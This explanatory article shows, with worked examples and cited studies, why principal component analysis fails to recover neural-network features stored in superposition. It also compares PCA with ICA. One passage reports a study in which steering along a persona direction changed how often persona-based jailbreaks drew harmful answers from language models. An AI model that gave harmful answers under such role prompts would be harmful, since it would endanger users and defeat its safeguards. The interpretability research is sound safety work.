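# Why Principal Component Analysis Fails to Recover Features in Superposition

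## What PCA computes and what superposition is

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that uses fewer numbers to describe data with many coordinates. It finds the direction along which the data points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers use it to study neural networks because a network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and PCA can find the few directions in which that list varies most with little computation. Many researchers think that networks store more properties of their inputs than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. When this happens, the directions that PCA finds generally do not match the directions that represent those properties.

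### Activations, features and directions

A layer of a network turns each input, or each token of a text (a word or part of a word), into a vector of d numbers called the activation, h. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. Its value is zero when the property is absent.

It is hard to say exactly which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and loosely settled on defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a single neuron (one coordinate of the activation). They admit that this is slightly circular. Any such definition is meant to separate cat and car, which look like features, from cat-plus-car and cat-minus-car, which look like mixtures. All four are equally good as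 vectors, so a method that works only with vectors can easily return the mixtures.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation is approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each scaled by that feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, W is the d × n matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and f is the list of n feature values. Wf is linear in f, but the feature values are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

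Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle around which some language models place the days of the week. But PCA is itself a linear method, so assuming h = Wf favors it. If PCA cannot find the feature directions even in activations that are sums of them, curved representations are not the cause.

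Most features are also thought to be sparse, meaning zero on most inputs. For example, a feature for Martin Luther King would be zero on most tokens, since few refer to him. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes sparsity part of the hypothesis by requiring that no input has more than a fixed number of nonzero features. It also requires that feature values are never negative.

Superposition is the case n > d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at mutual right angles, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. To see what the overlap does, give every feature direction length 1 and read off feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ:

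wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The reading is the true value plus interference, which is the contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to wᵢ. Interference can be small because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with d, and because sparse features are rarely active together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition to the definition of superposition, that some decoder must be able to recover the feature values to a chosen accuracy. Without this condition, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify.

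Superposition differs from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated things, though people often use superposition to explain it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features lie along the two axes of a plane, with each axis representing one neuron. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the features are still perpendicular and don't interfere with each other.

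### What PCA computes

PCA takes a collection of activations and proceeds in four steps.

1. Subtract the mean activation h̄ from every activation, so that the cloud of points has its centre at the origin.
2. Form the covariance matrix C, the average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ over the data. This is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
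3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the unit vectors u for which Cu = λu for some number λ. Because C is symmetric, there is always a set of d of them at right angles to one another.
4. Rank them by λ, which is the variance of the data along u. The top-ranked eigenvector is the first principal component.

PCA does not use the data again after step 2, so two clouds of points with the same covariance matrix have the same principal components, however different they look on a plot.

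Now suppose that h = Wf. Centring gives h − h̄ = W(f − f̄), where f̄ is the mean of f, and putting this into step 2 gives

C = W Cov(f) Wᵀ

where Cov(f) is the n-by-n covariance matrix of the feature values. If the features are independent, Cov(f) has their variances on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and the product becomes a sum with one term per feature:

C = Var(f₁) w₁w₁ᵀ + Var(f₂) w₂w₂ᵀ + … + Var(fₙ) wₙwₙᵀ

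Each wwᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of pairwise products of the coordinates of w. Since w and −w give the same matrix, PCA can at best find a direction up to its sign.

PCA succeeds, for example, on two independent features with perpendicular unit directions w₁ and w₂, where the first is present (with value 1) on half of the inputs and the second on a tenth. A feature present on a fraction p of inputs has variance p(1 − p), so the variances are 0.25 and 0.09, and C = 0.25 w₁w₁ᵀ + 0.09 w₂w₂ᵀ. Because w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, Cw₁ = 0.25 w₁, so w₁ is an eigenvector. The same argument applies to w₂, so PCA returns exactly the two feature directions. Rotating the data rotates the components with it, so PCA also recovers the pair at 45 degrees. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore do not prevent PCA from recovering features.

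### Reconstructing activations and recovering features

PCA's exact guarantee concerns reconstruction. If we store each centred activation as k numbers and rebuild it with a linear map, projecting onto the first k principal components gives the smallest average squared error. By Pythagoras, the squared length of an activation is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts inside and orthogonal to the chosen subspace, so the subspace that keeps the most variance also has the smallest error. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) cites the Eckart–Young theorem for the general result that no linear map of the same rank has a smaller error.

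Recovery means finding a direction that matches a true feature direction up to sign and length. This is stricter than reconstruction or even reading a feature's value accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A probe, which is a direction for reading values, can still pick out "cat" perfectly if it is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, even though the probe is not the "cat" direction. Shi and colleagues accordingly treat identifying a feature's direction as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the feature's value can be read.

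Minimizing a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error determines a subspace but not the directions within it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer, and a linear one consists of two matrices, an encoder A and a decoder B. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) recounts that Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989) worked out the best such network, which projects the data onto the subspace of the top k principal components and so gives the same reconstruction as PCA. Kunin and colleagues explain that this does not determine the two matrices, because replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹, for any invertible k-by-k matrix G, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. PCA selects one set of axes within the subspace by requiring them to be at right angles and ordered by variance. These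 requirements do not improve the reconstruction, and they are not defined in terms of the features.

### The toy model

In a real network nobody knows f or W in advance. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a small network whose features they chose themselves. Its input is the list f of n feature values, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers, h = Wf, and then tries to rebuild it with the same matrix transposed and a bias b. They trained two versions:

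- linear output: f′ = WᵀWf + b
- ReLU output: f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature.

The basic experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" has 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and drops the other fifteen, outputting their average values instead. The ReLU model does the same when the features are dense (always active). As the features become sparser, it begins to store extra ones at angles other than 90 degrees. It first does this with the less important features, which it stores in antipodal pairs, where one direction is the exact negative of the other. The most important features begin to overlap with others later, and at high sparsity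 all the features overlap. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

The linear result is equivalent to scaling each feature by the square root of its importance and then running PCA, because the loss weights each feature's error by its importance. Without these weights, PCA would not favor any five of the twenty features, since all have the same variance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) reports that using one matrix for both encoding and decoding does not increase the loss at the optimum, but training does not always reach that optimum. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* describes conditions, including large initial weights, under which training stalls away from the principal subspace.

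This is PCA on the twenty feature values, used to choose what to compress into five dimensions. An interpretability researcher works after that compression, with only the five-dimensional activations h, and runs PCA on them to try to recover the columns of W. The toy model is useful here mainly because the correct columns are known.

Why does the linear model never gain from superposition? For uncorrelated features of equal variance, its loss is proportional to

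Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, shrinks as more features get vectors of length 1. The second, which they call interference, grows with any overlap between two features' vectors, whether positive or negative. Sparsity does not change the trade-off between the sums, because it scales both down together.

Take 20 equally important features in 5 dimensions. Dropping fifteen of them costs 15. Storing all twenty at full length brings the first sum to zero, but a lower bound that Shi and colleagues give puts the second at no less than 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Spreading the twenty vectors as evenly as possible and halving their lengths brings the total back to 15, which is a tie, and no arrangement goes lower. With unequal importances, dropping the least important features wins outright. (The argument needs uncorrelated features. When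 features are correlated, Prieto and colleagues show, overlap can help even a linear model.)

A ReLU changes the second sum. When one feature is active alone, a negative overlap produces a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so it adds no error. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two independent features share one dimension, along +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both are present, which has probability p². At p = 0.05 the total expected squared error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 when only one feature is stored and the other is always decoded as 0. The best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however sparse they are.

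The effect also holds at a much larger scale. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. The model stored more features than it had dimensions at every width they tested, and above a critical width it stored all 10,000.

These results demonstrate superposition in toy models, where the experimenters can look up W. In large language models, researchers infer it from indirect evidence. For example, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found a match between the toy model and four families of open models. The inference is open to dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, and Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the classic evidence from polysemantic neurons has more ordinary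 causes.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful example for PCA has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each feature is present with the same probability p, independently of the others, and has value 1 when present. Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane. Any two of the feature directions have dot product −1/2, so a single active feature causes only negative interference, which a ReLU removes.

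| Features present | h | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when one feature is present. When two are present, it identifies the right pair but gives each half its true strength. When all three are present, the activation is the same as when none are, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. These errors matter little at p = 0.05, because more than 99% of inputs have at most one feature present.

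On a scatter plot, about 86% of the activations then sit at the origin and about 4.5% at each corner of the triangle, with a few elsewhere. A person could draw the three feature directions by hand from this plot, but PCA computes its directions from only the 2-by-2 covariance matrix.

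## Too few components, all at right angles

PCA on a 2-by-2 covariance matrix gives two perpendicular components, but the triangle has three feature directions, 120 degrees apart. PCA therefore has too few components, and their right angles don't match the angles between the features. The mismatch in angles can be a problem even when there are enough components. In a network with exactly as many features as dimensions, PCA can still miss every feature if the features are not at right angles.

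### One component cannot match several features

In d dimensions, PCA returns at most d components. Each component can match at most one feature, so at least n − d of the n features are left unmatched.

Let every feature direction wᵢ have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap |wᵢ·wⱼ| between any two of them. Suppose that a component u, also of length 1, has a cosine of at least c in absolute value with two different features. Recovery ignores sign, so we can flip feature directions where necessary to make both cosines positive.

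1. Adding the two cosines gives u·(wᵢ + wⱼ) ≥ 2c.
2. The dot product of a vector with a unit vector is never larger than the vector's length, so 2c ≤ |wᵢ + wⱼ|.
3. The squared length of wᵢ + wⱼ is 2 + 2wᵢ·wⱼ, which is at most 2 + 2μ.
4. Therefore c ≤ √((1 + μ)/2).

If a component's cosine with one feature exceeds √((1 + μ)/2), its cosine with every other feature must be below that threshold. If a match has to exceed the threshold, each component matches at most one feature, so PCA recovers at most d of the n features. For μ = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.81, or an angle of about 36 degrees, which is a lenient standard for a match.

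Now take 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a lower limit on μ known as the Welch–Rankin bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

Here the limit is about 0.03. If the features reached it, every pair would be within two degrees of perpendicular, and the threshold would fall to 0.72, or 44 degrees. Even with this loose threshold, PCA would recover at most 1,000 features, a tenth of the total.

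The other 9,000 features have no component of their own. The 1,000 components are perpendicular and span the whole space, so the squared cosines between any feature and all the components add up to 1. If a feature's direction has no special relation to the components, its largest cosine with any of them is about 0.1. Together the components still rebuild every activation exactly, but none of them points along that feature.

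The bound weakens when some features are close together. Two features with an overlap of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, so a component halfway between them is 13 degrees from each. Antipodal pairs are the extreme case, because both features lie on the same line and one component can match both. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues uses such pairs over a wide range of sparsity. A network that stored all its features this way could have 2d features and still have enough components to match them.

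The triangle has no such pairs. Its largest overlap is 1/2, the smallest that the Welch–Rankin bound allows for three directions in a plane. If the first component lies exactly on w₁ = (1, 0), the second has to be (0, 1), which is 30 degrees from each of the lines through w₂ and w₃. Its cosines with them are 0.87 and −0.87, so it does not single out either. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions to store red, green and blue in two dimensions. In their example, the second component would measure green minus blue. Rotating both components by 15 degrees can bring each within 15 degrees of a feature, but the third feature is then 45 degrees from both.

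### Two features 60 degrees apart

Now consider two independent features in two dimensions, so that there are enough components. Let their directions be 60 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (1/2, √3/2)

If both features have variance 1, then C = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, and multiplying out gives

C(w₁ + w₂) = (3/2)(w₁ + w₂)

C(w₁ − w₂) = (1/2)(w₁ − w₂)

The components are therefore the two bisectors. The first lies halfway between the features, 30 degrees from each, and the second is 60 degrees from each. If the features are cat and car, the first component is cat plus car and the second is cat minus car.

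Unequal variances help the stronger feature. With variances 4 and 1, the diagonal entries of C are 4.25 and 0.75, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.43. The angle φ between the first component and w₁ satisfies

tan 2φ = 2 × 0.43 / (4.25 − 0.75) ≈ 0.25

so φ is about 7 degrees. The second component is then at 97 degrees, while w₂ is at 60, which leaves an error of 37 degrees.

| Variances of the two features | First component's angle from w₁ | Second component's angle from w₂ |
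|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 60° |
| 2 and 1 | 15° | 45° |
| 4 and 1 | 7° | 37° |
| 100 and 1 | less than 1° | 30° |

The second error is always 30 degrees larger than the first, because the second component has to be 90 degrees from the first while w₂ is only 60 degrees from w₁. More data would not help, since these angles come from the exact covariance matrix.

Two features that are closer to perpendicular are easier to find only if their variances differ enough. With equal variances, the components are the bisectors whatever the angle between the features, so two features 80 degrees apart are each 40 degrees from the first component. With an overlap of 0.1, variances of 2 and 1 put the first component within 6 degrees of the stronger feature, but variances of 1.1 and 1 leave it 29 degrees away.

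### Finding a direction, removing it and repeating

One way to compute PCA is to find the first component, subtract each activation's projection onto it, and repeat on what remains. When features overlap, this subtraction distorts the later directions even if the first component matches a feature exactly.

Suppose the search finds w₁ exactly in the 60-degree example. Subtracting the projection onto w₁ removes f₁w₁, but also the part of f₂w₂ that lies along w₁. This leaves w₂ as (0, √3/2), which is 30 degrees from its true direction. All the remaining data lie along this new direction, so any method of searching them would return the same wrong answer. In the triangle, the same step turns w₂ into (0, √3/2) and w₃ into (0, −√3/2), so two features that were 120 degrees apart end up opposite each other.

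In a large space, the damage builds up as more directions are removed. Removing k perpendicular directions in d dimensions leaves a typical unrelated feature direction with about √(1 − k/d) of its length, which is also the cosine of the angle between what is left and the original. After 500 removals in 1,000 dimensions, a typical remaining feature points about 45 degrees away from its true direction, even if no two features overlap by more than a few hundredths.

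Subtracting only f₁w₁ would be cleaner, but it requires the true value of f₁. Measuring f₁ takes a probe perpendicular to w₂, and the search has not yet found w₂.

Elhage and colleagues raise this problem for interpretability in general. They suggest that without superposition, researchers could proceed somewhat like the Gram–Schmidt process, which builds perpendicular axes one at a time. Researchers would identify an interpretable direction and remove it, which would make the next one easier to find. With superposition, they can't simply remove a direction, even if they know it is a feature direction.

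### Right angles depend on the inner product

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. PCA uses the ordinary dot product. In the 60-degree example, stretching the plane by a factor of √3 along w₁ − w₂ makes the features perpendicular. Measuring angles after the stretch is the same as using a different inner product. PCA on the stretched data would recover both features if their variances differed.

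Any d linearly independent directions in a d-dimensional space are orthogonal under some inner product, but constructing it from those directions requires already knowing the features. No inner product can make more than d features orthogonal, because nonzero orthogonal vectors are always linearly independent. So even with a better inner product, PCA would still return at most d components, too few to give each feature its own.

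*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training does not determine whether the dot product is the right inner product. In the last step of a language model, the probability of each next word depends on the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, these dot products stay the same. The training objective depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions, even though the angles between word vectors can be quite different.

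Park and colleagues propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as English-to-French and male-to-female, are perpendicular. They estimate it from the inverse of the word vectors' covariance matrix. Across 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in that model, but in Gemma 2B it did not reflect the concepts' meanings. These tests used word vectors and did not cover the intermediate layers. This inner product would not help PCA on the same word vectors, because it gives them equal variance in every direction, and PCA ranks directions by variance.

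*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the evidence for this inner product by showing that the same transformation makes almost everything look perpendicular, including words for joy and sadness, categories made of random words, and concepts in an untrained model's word vectors. Random directions in a space of high dimension d typically have cosines of only about 1/√d, so near-perpendicularity is weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The criticism does not affect the argument about training, which is algebraic and does not rely on these measurements.

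The choice matters more in some parts of a network than in others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the subspace of the leading components survives shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling, but not invertible linear maps in general. In a standard attention layer, which compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot products, such a map can change the queries and keys without changing the model's output. PCA on the keys can therefore give different results for two versions of the same model. The same change does not affect the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, so this objection does not apply there. Yao and colleagues also note that difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on inputs without a property from the average on inputs with it, needs no inner product.

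### PCA on a narrow set of inputs

PCA may be reasonable when the inputs are narrow enough. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of correlated features, where the features in each set were either all zero or all nonzero. The model as a whole used superposition, but it stored the features within each set nearly at right angles to one another, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call a local almost-orthogonal basis.

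On inputs that activate only one set, the active features are nearly perpendicular and few enough for each to have its own component. Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA may be justified on such inputs if real networks have the same structure. The variances still have to differ enough to outweigh the remaining overlaps. The toy model does not always have room for this arrangement. With less space, it puts correlated features close together, and with even less it stores only their sum, so PCA can at best find that sum.

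In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They generated 1,200 responses per role, discarded those that did not fit the role, and averaged the activations for each role. They then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

The first component ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' default Assistant behavior lay almost at the end of this range, but nearer the middle on each of the next nine components. Adding the first component's direction to the models' activations changed how readily they took on other personas and how often persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get harmful answers) succeeded.

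Lu and colleagues compared this component with a difference-in-means vector, the average default activation minus the average role vector. At the middle layer, the cosine between them was above 0.71 in all three models, which is far above chance but still allows an angle of almost 45 degrees. Steering with the two directions had similar effects. But when the researchers used them to keep activations from drifting too far from the Assistant end, the component reduced harmful responses less than the difference vector did. In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles at all, so they recommend the difference vector.

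The later components were harder to interpret and less consistent across models. Roles' positions on the first component had correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to either. Forcing the components to be at right angles would produce this kind of decline, but the later components could also just capture weaker differences between roles.

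Much of the success probably comes from the choice of data. The researchers picked prompts that made the persona vary, and averaging over many responses removed much of the variation due to individual questions. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model.

Elhage and colleagues themselves doubt that local bases are enough for safety work. They want to make claims about everything a model might do, such as that it will never deliberately deceive people, which requires accounting for its features on all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. A feature that is zero on every chosen input contributes nothing to the covariance matrix, so PCA on those inputs cannot find it.

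## Why variance leaves feature directions undetermined

PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can separate two perpendicular features only if their variances differ. Suppose that two independent features have perpendicular unit directions w₁ and w₂ and the same variance σ². Every unit vector in their plane has the form u = cos θ w₁ + sin θ w₂, and

Cu = σ²(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ)u = σ²u

Every direction in the plane is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ². If the features are cat and car, then cat plus car and cat minus car are as valid a pair of components as cat and car.

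The same holds for any number of perpendicular features with equal variances. On the subspace they span, C is σ² times the identity matrix, so any set of perpendicular axes in that subspace fits equally well. PCA software still returns one set, but which one depends on rounding errors and details of the algorithm.

This indeterminacy can affect the network as well as the analysis. Elhage and colleagues note that when all the features in the toy model are equally important and always active, nothing singles out the individual features, so the model stores arbitrary directions instead.

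### Evenly spread directions

The triangle of three features in a plane has the same problem. If each feature has variance σ², adding up the three matrices wwᵀ gives diagonal entries of 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 and 0 + 3/4 + 3/4, and the off-diagonal entries cancel:

C = 1.5σ² I

At p = 0.05, the variance is about 0.071 in every direction. The scatter plot has three distinct corners, but a round Gaussian cloud can have the same covariance matrix.

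A set of n unit vectors w in d dimensions is a tight frame if the matrices wwᵀ add up to (n/d) I. The vectors from the center of a regular polygon or tetrahedron to its corners are examples. If the features are independent with equal variance σ² and their directions form a tight frame, then C = (n/d)σ² I and PCA has no preferred axes.

Tight frames also have the least total interference. The sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i and j, including i = j, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of WWᵀ. These d eigenvalues add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at n²/d, when they are all equal. For 20 features in 5 dimensions this minimum is 80. Subtracting the 20 terms with i = j gives 60, the lower bound that Shi and colleagues give. So when squared interference is at its minimum, the covariance matrix contains no information about individual directions.

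A ReLU network does not exactly minimize this sum, because negative overlaps add less to its loss. But the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found for equally important features include antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, all of which are tight frames within their own subspaces. The model often places several of these shapes at right angles to one another. For a triangle and an antipodal pair in three dimensions, the eigenvalues are 1.5σ², 1.5σ² and 2σ², so PCA finds the line through the pair but no particular axes in the triangle's plane. If all the features are in antipodal pairs, there is one component for each pair, but every eigenvalue is 2σ², so the axes are again arbitrary.

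Random directions are only roughly evenly spread. For 10,000 of them in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie between about 4.7σ² and 17.3σ², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result from random matrix theory. PCA therefore has a definite first component, which points where the feature directions are slightly more crowded. Its squared cosines with the 10,000 features add up to about 17.3, so a typical cosine is about 0.04. The largest is about 0.16, which means the nearest feature is about 80 degrees away from the component.

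### Nearly equal variances

Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but near ties cause similar trouble. If two perpendicular features have variances λ₁ and λ₂ and covariance c in the sample, the first component makes an angle φ with the stronger feature, where

tan 2φ = 2c / (λ₁ − λ₂)

A small covariance can therefore produce a large rotation if the gap between the variances is also small. For example, two independent features that are present on 50% and 45% of inputs have variances of 0.25 and 0.2475. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, chance typically gives them a covariance of about 0.0025, which is as large as the gap and rotates the component by about 32 degrees. With a million inputs, the rotation is typically about 6 degrees.

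Sampling noise can also help PCA by accident. A feature present on 1% of inputs appears about 100 times in 10,000 inputs, give or take 10. Two such features will often have sample variances that differ by 10% or more, even if their true variances are equal, while their chance correlation is only about 0.01. PCA then finds components within a few degrees of both feature directions. With 1,000 features, the sample variances fall in the same narrow range, so neighboring ones differ by less than a tenth of a percent. These differences are well below the chance correlations, so each component mixes many features.

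Unequal frequencies mainly help PCA separate the most common features. Prieto and colleagues note that word frequencies in text follow a power law. If the frequency of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r, neighboring features differ in variance by a fraction of about 1/r, while chance correlations in N inputs are about 1/√N. Separating perpendicular features near rank 1,000 would then take at least a million inputs. Small variance gaps may also partly explain why Lu and colleagues found later persona components less consistent across models than the first.

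### Correlated features

When features have equal variances, correlations between them can determine the principal components, but those components are generally mixtures of the features. If two perpendicular features w₁ and w₂ have equal variance σ² and a positive correlation ρ, the components are (w₁ + w₂)/√2, with variance σ²(1 + ρ), and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, with variance σ²(1 − ρ). Each component is 45 degrees from both features, however weak the correlation is.

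Sparsity also determines whether the toy model stores two correlated features separately or only as their sum. Elhage and colleagues trained it on six features in three pairs. The two features in a pair, a and b, were always active together, but their values were independent. When the features were very sparse, the model arranged all six in a hexagon, with each pair side by side. As they became denser, the model began to store (a + b)/√2 and drop (a − b)/√2. With very dense features, its solution was equivalent to PCA.

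Keeping the sum a + b helps the network more than keeping the difference a − b, because the sum varies more. If pairs are rarely active and their values, when active, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, (a + b)/√2 has seven times the variance of (a − b)/√2. Once the network has dropped the difference, no analysis of its activations can separate a from b.

Prieto and colleagues studied a case where many correlated features share a few dimensions and remain distinguishable. They trained a ReLU autoencoder on Wikipedia passages, each represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Each word is a feature, so the correlations are realistic and the correct directions are known.

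Their analysis explains how overlap between correlated features can help even a linear model. If the centred feature values vary in no more than d dimensions, a linear autoencoder of width d can rebuild them exactly, and the interference on feature i is

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

with fᵢ measured from its mean. The other features supply exactly the part of the reading that a short vector wᵢ leaves out. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors this arrangement because the squared lengths of the vectors need to add up to only d, compared with about n if every feature has a vector of length 1.

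Real text meets the condition only approximately. In the trained ReLU model, an input containing only "Christmas" gave a reading of about 0.2 for that word instead of the correct value of 1. Related words such as "December" raised the reading, and interference improved it in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false readings when the related words appeared without "Christmas".

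### The circle of months

January shares passages with February and December more often than with August. Prieto and colleagues ran PCA on the twelve directions that a model with 1,000 dimensions had learned for the months, and the first two components showed the months in order around a circle. PCA on the month columns of the original word data also gave a circle.

The plane of this circle is meaningful, but its two axes are not the twelve month directions and may not be well determined. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the components come in pairs with equal variances, one following the cosine of the month's angle and the other the sine. The first component could then run from January to July or from April to October, depending on small irregularities in the data. This analysis also started from the twelve month directions, whereas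 PCA on the activations for whole passages would generally mix the months with thousands of other words.

A plot can show clear structure even when the network stores the features poorly. Words for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance still formed clusters by topic. In wider models, the month directions moved closer to right angles and the circle disappeared.

PCA's success here depends on whether the circle is one feature or twelve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) treats such circles as single features with more than one dimension. On that view, PCA should recover the plane, and PCA on the months does. If the months are instead twelve one-dimensional features, PCA finds the subspace where they vary most but none of the features themselves.

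Prieto and colleagues show that compressing twelve one-dimensional features is enough to produce a circle, so a circle alone does not show that a model uses a two-dimensional feature. They also give a case where the computation depends on the plane containing the circle. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranged the numbers in circles, although no two numbers were correlated in its data. Keeping only the directions that encoded the relevant sines and cosines preserved 94% accuracy, while removing them left 3%. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread argues that it matters more that features add and scale linearly than that each has one dimension, and that most interpretability methods should adapt easily to multidimensional features.

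### Kurtosis and independent component analysis

Information beyond the covariance matrix can break the tie between equal variances. One source is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and large for a quantity that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. For a feature that is either present or absent,

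excess kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

At p = 0.01 this is about 95.

If two independent features of this kind have perpendicular directions, the variance is the same in every direction in their plane, but the excess kurtosis varies. At angle θ from the first feature, it is 95(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which peaks at 95 along both features and falls to 47.5 halfway between them. Along a direction that mixes 100 such features equally, the excess kurtosis is below 1 and the data look almost Gaussian.

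Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. It first whitens the data by rescaling them along the principal components until every direction has variance 1. This removes all the information that PCA uses. ICA then rotates the axes to make the projections as non-Gaussian as possible. Whitening also makes d independent features perpendicular if their original directions were linearly independent. ICA can therefore recover both features in the 60-degree example without being given the right inner product, whereas PCA returned the bisectors.

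ICA does not solve superposition because it returns at most d directions, which are perpendicular after whitening. In the triangle, excess kurtosis is the same in every direction, so it does not identify the features. Skewness, which uses third powers and so distinguishes a direction from its opposite, does peak at the three features, but two perpendicular axes cannot match all three.

Interference also weakens the signal in larger spaces. With 10,000 features spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, each present on 1% of inputs, interference lowers the excess kurtosis along a feature's direction from 95 to about 1, which is still well above the value of about 0.03 along a random direction.

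Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They used a million activations from each layer and scaled each activation to length 1, because unusually large ones made the fitting unstable. They then sampled 50 components per model, and human annotators gave 127 of the 150 high-confidence labels, such as "after", "Turkish language" and "gaming language". A second expert tested each label with prompts that should or should not activate the component, and judged 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported.

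The results also fit the idea that non-Gaussian directions are easier to interpret. Six of the eight components that the annotators could not label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, while almost all of those they labeled with high confidence were above 2. But the most non-Gaussian components tended to respond to single tokens or short phrases, so ICA may favor narrow features over those that depend on broad context. The audit covered only ICA components, so it does not show how many PCA components the same annotators could have labeled.

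Sparse probing compares ICA and PCA directly. For each class in a dataset, such as world news, the test picks the few components that best separate that class from the others and trains a classifier only on those. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, classifiers using ICA components were consistently more accurate than those using PCA components in all three models.

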